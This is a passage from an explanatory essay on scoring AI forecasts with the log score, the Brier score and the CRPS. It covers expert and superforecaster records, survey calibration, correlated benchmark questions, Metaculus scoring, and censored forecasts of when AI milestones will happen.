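The four outcomes were closely linked, so the experts' lead of 6.01 bits is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. With independent outcomes, the lead would be a Bayes factor of about 65, and a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the right probabilities would now be 98.5% sure that the experts had them. The experts also forecast poorly, losing 8.96 bits in total, more than twice the 4 bits that someone would lose by giving each outcome 50%. On the IMO, they gave about the same probability as Christiano did in his losing bet with Yudkowsky.

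Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH seems to have come from not knowing about a recent result. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best result in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% in the summer of 2022. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. Steinhardt thought some of them might have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva sooner.

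Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The institute's summary gives accuracy in standard deviations without naming the scoring rule, so the difference can't be converted into bits. Kučinskas and colleagues write that the institute typically uses the Brier score, but it may have used a different one here.

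The climate questions suggest how both findings can be true. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

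Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat the trend method. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the four AI outcomes.

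A comparison like this would be awkward under the log score because an extended trend line gives a single number, which has no log score until someone adds a spread around it. Whether the line beats the forecasters can then depend on the spread chosen. The CRPS can score the number directly.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on catastrophic risks up to 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The experts' six bits therefore help little in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise calls it an open problem to extend the methods that work for short-range forecasts to long-range ones.

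More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would increase the experts' lead by 3.17 bits, while a no would reduce it by 0.12 bits.

### Medians and ranges

In a more recent survey, participants' benchmark forecasts were mostly good. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers with the organisers. Participants gave a central estimate for each quantity and could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Between 111 and 149 people gave a range on each question.

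| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
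| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that participants had claimed. This is much better than Carlini found, although people who volunteer a range may be better at setting one than those who don't. There were also only seven outcomes, so one unusual year could have moved all the percentages. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards after publication, so the share for that question may reflect an older figure.

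The forecast that looks best in the table was accurate partly by accident. Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, and others answered afterwards. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. Combining the groups produced a median of 40%, less than a point from the truth.

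Actual revenue was nearly double the median forecast. The survey page gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the page's figure, and the same growth from the true figure would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, so the error in the starting figure explains only part of the miss.

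Log loss can't be computed from a median alone. Suppose two people both gave a median of $16 billion, but one thought there was a 10% chance of more than $20 billion and the other a 10% chance of more than $40 billion. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the second person's log loss is 7.2 bits lower, even though their medians are equally wrong.

Survey participants also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas by the end of the year. The log score applies to these forecasts without any assumptions. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The log losses were 0.74, 0.62 and 1.74 bits, a total of 3.10, compared with 3 bits for forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area,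 persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so the organisers couldn't resolve that question.

These participants weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That group scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy gave little indication of whose long-run view was right.

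The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in 2025, gathers forecasts from a broader group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

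In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP, with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. On benchmarks, experts did better than superforecasters, as they had in the XPT.

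Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, and several were still far too low:

- On FrontierMath, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.
- Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, four times in five, software tasks that take a person three hours. It could by April. Todd had forecast six hours, which seemed on track.
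- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

Todd counts three forecasts that fell inside the stated ranges and two that missed, both because progress was faster than expected. If these were independent 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five 26% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. The sizes of the misses are more striking, but measuring them in bits would require the full forecast distributions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, has an appendix on estimating distributions for the pooled answers, so it should be possible to compute a log score for the panel as a whole.

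The timing of the review also favours a finding of underestimation. A record score can't fall, so a benchmark forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low could already be seen to be wrong in October, whereas one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd's list was therefore bound to include more of the forecasts that were too low. Timing doesn't explain why actual results passed some forecasts by a wide margin more than a year early.

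Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. Todd also didn't appreciate that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

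The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem of this kind by December 2027, so the surprisal was 3.84 bits. Todd had expected the FrontierMath benchmark to remain difficult for longer, and had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

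Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a breakthrough was about 2054. That median can't be directly compared with a 7% chance by 2027, even though it sounds far worse, because researchers with the same median can give very different probabilities to a breakthrough by 2027. A researcher who spread half of their probability evenly over the 30 years from 2025 to 2054 would have given 5% to the three years up to the end of 2027, for a surprisal of 4.32 bits, only half a bit more than Todd's. A researcher with the same median who thought it impossible before 2040 would have an infinite log loss.

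Reviewers also have to check that the numbers they score are probabilities. Readers found that, for one question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had presented panelists' forecasts of how the panel itself would later answer as the chances of the events. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose an answer may well think that answer has almost no chance of being true. The institute has since revised the text.

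### A scenario graded by its pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about the next few years of AI with many dates and figures but no probabilities, so the log score can't grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, instead measured how fast real events were progressing compared with it. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

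OpenAI's valuation gives a rough idea of the method. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, roughly one third of the scenario's pace. The scenario also had SWE-Bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

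Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. When they gave equal weight to each prediction instead of each category, the February pace had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. They judged that most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions, such as AI agents that were impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

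The pace for coding tasks also depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model at the time, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Someone has to decide which curve was the forecast before using a proper scoring rule.

Todd puts the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He also notes that it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a pace below 100%. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

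People can use this pace to update the scenario's dates. In the original, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) over the course of 2027. At 65% of the original speed, that rise would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

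But how surprising a pace of 65% is depends on how confident the authors were. Suppose they had published a bell curve for the pace, centred on 100%. With the February estimate of 65%, a curve with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points would have scored about 0.5 bits better than one with a standard deviation of 20 points. With the July estimate of 75%, the narrower curve would have scored about 0.4 bits better.

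## How much a set of AI questions can prove

Scored records of AI forecasts are short. The experts' 65-to-1 lead over the superforecasters in the XPT came from only four outcomes, and a lead on so few questions may be luck. The chance that a lead is luck depends on the number of questions and how closely their answers are linked. If two people answered different questions, their scores may not be comparable.

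### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions, and one states the true probability p while the other states q. The first gains D(p‖q) bits per question on average. A 20-to-1 lead is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so the expected lead reaches that level after

n = 4.32 / D(p‖q)

questions. *Testing quantum mechanics* (2013) recommends the same divergence to physicists who want to know, before they run an experiment, how much evidence a given number of trials should produce.

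If the true chance is 1% and the forecasters say 1% and 0.1%, then

D = 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.999) = 0.0332 − 0.0129 = 0.0203 bits,

and n is about 213. If the true chance is 70% and the forecasters say 70% and 60%, then

D = 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) = 0.1557 − 0.1245 = 0.0312 bits,

and n is about 139. No AI forecasting record described so far has that many independent questions on which two people disagreed by ten points.

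These numbers of questions only make the *expected* lead 20 to 1. After 139 questions, the forecaster who says 70% has about an even chance of leading by that much, and the one who says 60% is ahead about 10% of the time. A 90% chance of a 20-to-1 lead takes about 370 questions. For the rare event, the better forecaster has only a 36% chance of a 20-to-1 lead after 213 questions, because the event must happen at least three times. There is a 12% chance that it never happens, which leaves the forecaster who said 0.1% ahead by about 7 to 1.

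In practice neither forecaster is exactly right. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general result that the expected lead grows with each question by the difference between the two forecasters' KL divergences from the truth. If the true chance is 65%, forecasts of 60% and 70% are almost equally wrong. The expected lead then favours the 60% forecast, but takes about 6,100 questions to reach 20 to 1.

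The Brier score has the same problem. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events with a true chance of 50% and a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off. The error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Over 100 questions, luck also moves the average by about 0.01, so about 16% of the time this forecaster still beats one who knows the true chances. Over 400 questions, this falls to 2%. The chances are about the same with the log score.

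By MacKay's rule of thumb, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points, a gap between their average Brier scores over 100 questions doesn't mean much unless it exceeds 0.02. MacKay won a prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches and, applying this rule, concludes that the win was probably luck.

Luck matters more when many people compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 yes/no questions scored by squared error. When one contestant's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and the other's by 15, the more accurate contestant won 78% of the time. With 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

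This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score. Contestants who are 10 points off scatter around the truth, and there are so many of them that a few will have erred toward what happened on most of the questions. When even the best contestants were 15 points off, the winner came from the top of the field more often, but still less often than most people would guess.

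Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but acknowledged that this is unrealistic. People who read the same news about AI tend to be wrong in the same direction. His warning still seems right for a survey like AI Digest's, which had hundreds of participants and only seven results. The participant who came closest may have been a good forecaster, but someone would have come closest even if all of them were equally skilled.

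### Ten benchmarks and one pace of progress

All of these calculations assumed independent questions. Benchmark results usually rise together, because the same new models set the records on all of them.

Suppose AI progress in any year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and nobody knows which in advance. Ten benchmark questions each have a 90% chance of resolving yes in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. A forecaster who says 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated over many such years, since half of all the questions resolve yes. In any single year, though, the forecaster will probably look badly calibrated. At least nine of the ten questions will resolve the same way in about 74% of years, compared with only 2% if the questions were independent.

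A joint forecast gives a probability to each combination of answers. Someone who understands the hidden pace would give any particular set of nine yeses and one no a probability of

½ × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 = 1.94%,

for a log loss of 5.7 bits. The forecaster who says 50% on every question has in effect given the same combination a probability of 1 in 1,024, for a log loss of 10 bits. A third forecaster could simply bet on a fast year and say 90% every time.

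| Log loss in bits (lower is better) | Nine yeses, one no | One yes, nine noes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Joint forecast | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 90% on every question | 4.7 | 30.0 |

The bold forecaster has the best score in the fast year, one bit ahead of the joint forecast, but that bit comes only from guessing the pace correctly, which was a coin flip. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of AI forecasters. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a system that treated one result as certain had about an even chance of an excellent score. Researchers who test many systems and pick the top one may be picking a system that took a large risk and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, and moving the date of the forecasts as well as the date of the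 outcomes, so that one election can affect only one period.

Linked questions also exaggerate the evidence for one forecaster over another when the two disagree about the pace. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 75% chance of a fast year and a pessimist thinks 25%. The optimist should then say 70% on each question and the pessimist 30%. After nine yeses and one no, adding up the log losses puts the optimist ahead by 9.8 bits, or almost 900 to 1. But they disagreed only about the chance of a fast year. The optimist thought a fast year three times as likely as the pessimist did, so the result favours the optimist by 3 to 1, or 1.6 bits.

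The experts' lead in the XPT could shrink in the same way. If a single underlying rate of AI progress drove all four AI outcomes, together they might provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much. With ten benchmarks, as in the example, the share of questions that resolve yes varies from year to year as much as it would with 1.48 independent questions. With 100 benchmarks, the equivalent number is only 1.55. Adding another year would help far more, as would adding questions that depend on something other than what drives the benchmarks. Prieto's review found forecasts that were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing hardware, so at least some AI questions don't move together. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set,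 because they increase statistical power and limit how much forecasters can gain from luck. But a big enough event affects almost everything, and Paleka and colleagues give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

Organisers can recover some of what is lost if the questions resolve one at a time, like the matches in McCutcheon's knockout tournament. After one yes, someone who understands the hidden pace would put 90% on a fast year and 82% on a yes to the next question. After two yeses, they would put 89% on another yes. The scores for these successive forecasts add up to the same 5.7 bits as the joint forecast.

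If all ten questions resolve on the same day, forecasters have no chance to update, and filling in probabilities for all 1,024 combinations would be tedious. The organiser could instead ask one more question, "How many of the ten will resolve yes?" The forecaster who understands the hidden pace gives a count of nine a probability of 19.4%, while one who treats the questions as independent coin flips gives it 1.0%. If the count is nine, their log losses are 2.4 and 6.7 bits. This 4.3-bit gap equals the gap between the joint forecast and the ten separate ones, because in this example the count contains all the information about the pace.

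Weighting the questions is a cruder fix. Metaculus usually lowers the weight of a tournament question if it is highly correlated with others. If each of the ten benchmark questions counted for one tenth, the optimist's lead over the pessimist would fall from 9.8 bits to 1.0, much closer to the correct 1.6. But no single weight is right for every outcome. With eight yeses and two noes, the unweighted lead would be 7.3 bits, while the evidence about the pace would still be worth 1.6 bits.

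Weights also can't reward people for understanding how the questions are linked. Someone who understands that the questions depend on the same hidden pace and someone who thinks they are independent both enter 50% on each question, so they get the same score whatever the weights are.

### Hard questions, easy questions and skipped ones

A forecaster's raw average depends heavily on which questions they answered. Someone who knows the true chances will average 1 bit per question on coin flips, but only 0.19 bits on events with a 3% chance. In a tournament with equal numbers of both, they will average 0.60 bits. If they skip the coin flips, their average falls to 0.19 with no change in skill.

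A forecast's score can depend far more on the question than on which model answers it. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) had seven leading AI models forecast 40 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold after reading a briefing on each. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. In two other sets of questions, where the writers of the briefings had known the outcomes, the question's share was 77% and 61%. Jenkins and Cardei caution that seven models are too few to give a reliable figure for the model's share. Leading models are also fairly similar, so a group that included bad forecasters would presumably show a larger share. An earlier analysis of ForecastBench that they cite put the question's share at about 62%.

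Even on a fixed set of questions, the mix determines which skills count. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions, and has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster looks clearly better under the Brier score, where lower is better, but the two almost tie under the log score. If the second forecaster gets that 0.15 from calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, the average log scores are 0.50 and 0.49 bits.

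Dividing each score by a simple forecast's score doesn't solve the problem. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half the days with one where it rains on a tenth. Always forecasting the local frequency gives Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09. Being 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the score in both places, but after the division, that error counts almost three times as much in the dry place. MacKay concludes there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events have different frequencies.

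Metaculus's Baseline score compares each forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. Let p be the probability given to the actual outcome and N the number of possible answers. For questions about numbers or dates, let f be the forecast's density at the outcome and u the density of an even spread over the question's range.

- Yes/no and multiple choice: 100 × (1 + log₂ p / log₂ N), where log₂ N is 1 for a yes/no question.
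- Numbers and dates: 50 × ln(f/u).

An even spread is often very easy to beat. About 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve no, so someone who said 30% on all of them without reading them would average about +12, just below the site's average of +13. The comparison is rough because Metaculus averages scores over time and counts zero for the period before a person's first forecast. On events with a true chance of 3%, a forecast of 3% averages +81.

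On numerical questions, the Baseline score depends on the width of the question's range, as the scores in Prieto's review did. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly between 60% and 80% for the best result on a benchmark, and the result is 70%. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100%, the forecast is five times as dense as an even spread over the whole range and scores +80. If it allows only 50 to 100%, the forecast is 2.5 times as dense and scores +46. Changing the range alone moves the score by about 35 points, far more than the site's average score of +13 on such questions.

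**Peer scores.** The same notation gives a formula for the Peer score:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p for everyone else).

For example, suppose Farah, Gus and Hana forecast two questions, and both resolve yes.

| | Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First question* | | | |
| Farah | 80% | +68 | +93 |
| Gus | 50% | 0 | +22 |
| Hana | 20% | −132 | −115 |
| *Second question* | | | |
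| Farah | 20% | −132 | +104 |
| Gus | 10% | −232 | 0 |
| Hana | 5% | −332 | −104 |

Farah's +93 on the first question is ln 0.8 = −0.22 minus the average of ln 0.5 and ln 0.2, which is −1.15, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero. The second question surprised all three, so their Baseline scores are all poor, but Farah's Peer score is even better than on the first. An outcome that nobody expected doesn't lower her record relative to the others'.

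Peer scores can't show that a whole field underestimated AI progress. If everyone had given an IMO gold medal an 8% chance, everyone would have had a Peer score of zero, although each would have lost 3.64 bits. Peer scores also depend on who else took part, so +15 against casual users means something different from +15 against professionals.

Other researchers make similar adjustments to the Brier score. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score on each question, so a negative result means a system did better than average. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench adjusts scores on questions built from datasets in the same way as scores on market questions, except that it estimates the difficulty of the dataset questions from the results of all the methods on the benchmark.

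Adjusting for difficulty doesn't solve the problem of skipped questions. Metaculus's tournament totals count skipped questions as zero, so people have reason to answer when they expect to beat the others and to skip when they expect to do worse. That is probably fine, since a person who knows nothing about a subject has little to add. Ranking by average score would be riskier. On one 2026 leaderboard, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut ranked fifth by average Peer score but 15th by total. It had answered only 71 of 99 questions, and its average of 23.2 had a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 35.

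In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) suggest making everyone answer every question, which removes the incentive to pick easy ones. Alternatively, the site could assume that people agree with the community median until they enter a forecast. Someone who noticed that the median was badly wrong and did nothing would then get the median's bad score. But this doesn't reward the people who forecast first, before there is a median worth copying.

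### Professionals against bots in 2026

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid most of these problems. AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with one another, and the ten best face a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus compares the teams only on questions that both answered, using

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. It chooses the bot team by its members' scores on a separate set of questions, so a bot that got into the team by luck has no reason to stay lucky. This is a good safeguard against the effect that Aldous described.

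*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equal, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
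| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(The last interval is calculated from the p-value.)

A gap of 0.26 points means that, on a typical question, the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.003 times as much probability as the bots did. The spring interval implies that the gap on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is 70 times as large. With that much noise, it would take almost 20,000 shared questions, rather than the spring tournament's 99, for a gap of 0.26 to be two standard errors above zero.

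The formula for a 20-to-1 lead gives a much smaller number, about 1,150 questions, but this is again only the expected lead. The standard deviation of the total after 1,150 questions would be about twice that lead, so the bots would be ahead roughly 30% of the time. The two teams differed a good deal on individual questions, but each was closer on some of them, so their average scores were almost equal.

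The same number of questions is enough to detect a large gap. In the second quarter of 2025, 93 questions were enough to show that the professionals were better, because they gave the outcome about 1.22 times as much probability. So the narrowing between 2025 and 2026 is real, or at least too large to be explained by luck if the questions are independent. The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 is not evidence of a real change (p = 0.784). The 2026 results also don't prove that the teams are equal, since the summer interval is still consistent with either side leading by several points.

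Counting wins would have given a different impression. In the spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, the probability of a split that lopsided would be less than 1%. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. A team can win most questions by giving the likely answer slightly too high a probability, then lose everything it gained on the few questions where the unlikely answer turns out to be right.

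## Scoring a forecast date before the event has happened

A forecast of when AI will first run a large company without human help could resolve in 2028, in 2060 or never. People can still score it in the meantime, because each year that passes without the event is evidence about its timing. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call these cases censored and have worked out how to score them.

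### The log score for an unfinished event

Suppose a forecaster spreads probability over the years in which an event might happen, and someone grades the forecast at the end of year c, the cut-off. If the event hasn't happened, the grader has still observed an outcome, which is "later than c or never". The forecaster gave that outcome a probability, so the log score applies to it directly. Let q(t) be the probability the forecaster gave to year t, and S(c) the probability they gave to the event not having happened by the end of year c. Then

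- log loss = −log₂ q(t) if the event happened in year t, at or before the cut-off;
- log loss = −log₂ S(c) if it hasn't happened by the cut-off.

For exact dates, a density replaces q(t).

Two hypothetical forecasters each give the event a constant yearly chance of happening if it hasn't happened yet. The one who expects it sooner says 20%, and the other says 5%.

| | 20% a year | 5% a year | Who leads |
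|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of no event in three years | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.95³ = 85.7% | |
| Log loss after three years without the event | 0.97 bits | 0.22 bits | Slower, by 0.74 bits |
| Probability of the event in year four | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 10.2% | 0.95³ × 0.05 = 4.3% | |
| Log loss if it happens in year four | 3.29 bits | 4.54 bits | Faster, by 1.26 bits |

Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 20% chance of happening each year, if it hasn't happened already, and another gives it 5%. The 5% forecaster gains log₂(0.95/0.8) ≈ 0.25 bits on the other each year the event doesn't happen, and loses log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits in the year it does. The 20% forecaster therefore finishes ahead if the event happens within the first nine years.

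Until the event happens, the loss depends only on S(c), so forecasters who put most of their probability on late dates have the lowest losses. Someone who said "never" would have a perfect log loss of zero after three years, but an infinite loss if the event happened in year four.

People who expect early dates also had a chance to lead, so this is fairer to them than it looks. If the faster forecaster's 20% a year is correct, there is a 51% chance that the event hasn't happened by the end of year three, which leaves the slower forecaster 0.74 bits ahead. In the other 49% of cases, the event has happened and the faster forecaster leads by 1.5 to 2 bits. On average the faster forecaster is ahead by 0.49 bits, as a proper scoring rule requires.

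The earlier score was right for the evidence available at the time, even though the leader changed in year four. A reader who began with equal trust in both forecasters should be 63% confident in the slower one after three years without the event, and 70% confident in the faster one after the event happens.

The interim score doesn't depend on the part of the forecast beyond the cut-off. Suppose two people both gave an event a 10% chance by the end of 2026, but one has a median date of 2032 and the other of 2090. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, both score 0.15 bits. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a strictly proper score can identify the right probabilities only for dates that some cut-off might reach.

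### Cut-offs that depend on the outcome

The score for unfinished events is proper if the cut-off doesn't depend on when the event happens. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a short proof. Fix a cut-off, and let P be the chance the forecaster believes the event has of happening by then and Q the chance they report. The expected extra loss from misreporting is

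D(P‖Q) + P × D(believed timing‖reported timing),

where the first divergence is for the yes/no question of whether the event happens by the cut-off. The second compares the two distributions of dates, given that it does. Neither can be negative, so honesty is best for every fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is random, honesty is still best on average, provided that learning the cut-off would tell the forecaster nothing new about the date of the event.

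A review date chosen in advance, such as 31 December 2030, meets this condition. The condition can fail if organisers abandon a question when companies stop publishing their results, because companies sometimes do this when they are close to success. For example, if an event is equally likely to happen in 2027 or 2028, the organisers might abandon the question before 2027 begins in half of the cases in which the event would have happened that year. An abandoned question has a loss of zero whatever the forecast was. The event happens in 2027 in only a third of the remaining cases, so a forecaster does best by reporting 33% for that year, even though the true probability is 50%.

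Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, show that the log score can stop being proper if some cases never reach either the event or a cut-off, such as a question's deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI will never do some task, and an organiser sets a very late deadline for half of such questions and leaves the other half open forever. On average, 60% of the questions end with the event, 20% end at the deadline without it, and 20% are never scored. Three quarters of the scored questions ended with the event, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a 25% chance of "never" instead of the true 40%. Giving every question a final deadline, however distant, would remove the problem.

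The CRPS also needs a cut-off. It adds up Brier scores over deadlines, so the natural method is to add up only the scores for deadlines that have passed. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) explain why this is proper. An earlier version, the survival-CRPS, stops at the cut-off if the event has not happened by then, but if it has, the score also counts errors at later deadlines. This lets forecasters lower their expected penalty by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the cut-off. In one example that Rindt and colleagues constructed, a false forecast had a survival-CRPS of 1.65 and the true one had 3.88, where lower is better.

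### Grading only what has resolved

Grading only the events that have already happened favours forecasters who expect early dates. If the two forecasters above answered many questions and a reviewer graded only the events that happened within three years, the one who said 20% would lead by at least 1.5 bits on every graded question, even if 5% were the correct yearly chance.

Taggart and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated products that eventually fail. One forecaster states the correct probabilities given what they know, and another has the same information but expects failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who expected failures too early had an average CRPS of 0.237, better than the correct forecaster's 0.315. With all the products included and a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster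 scored better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

Yes/no questions with a deadline have the same problem. "Will AI do X by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes in any year, but it can normally resolve no only at the end. Suppose 100 such questions open at the start of 2027, each with a forecast of 40%, or 10% for each of the four years. By the end of 2028, about 20 have resolved yes and none have resolved no. Suppose another 100 questions, also given 40%, were due by the end of 2028, and 40 resolved yes and 60 resolved no. A calibration chart at that point would show that events given 40% happened about 50% of the time (60 out of 120), although every forecast was right. By the end of 2030, the figure would be 80 out of 200, the correct 40%.

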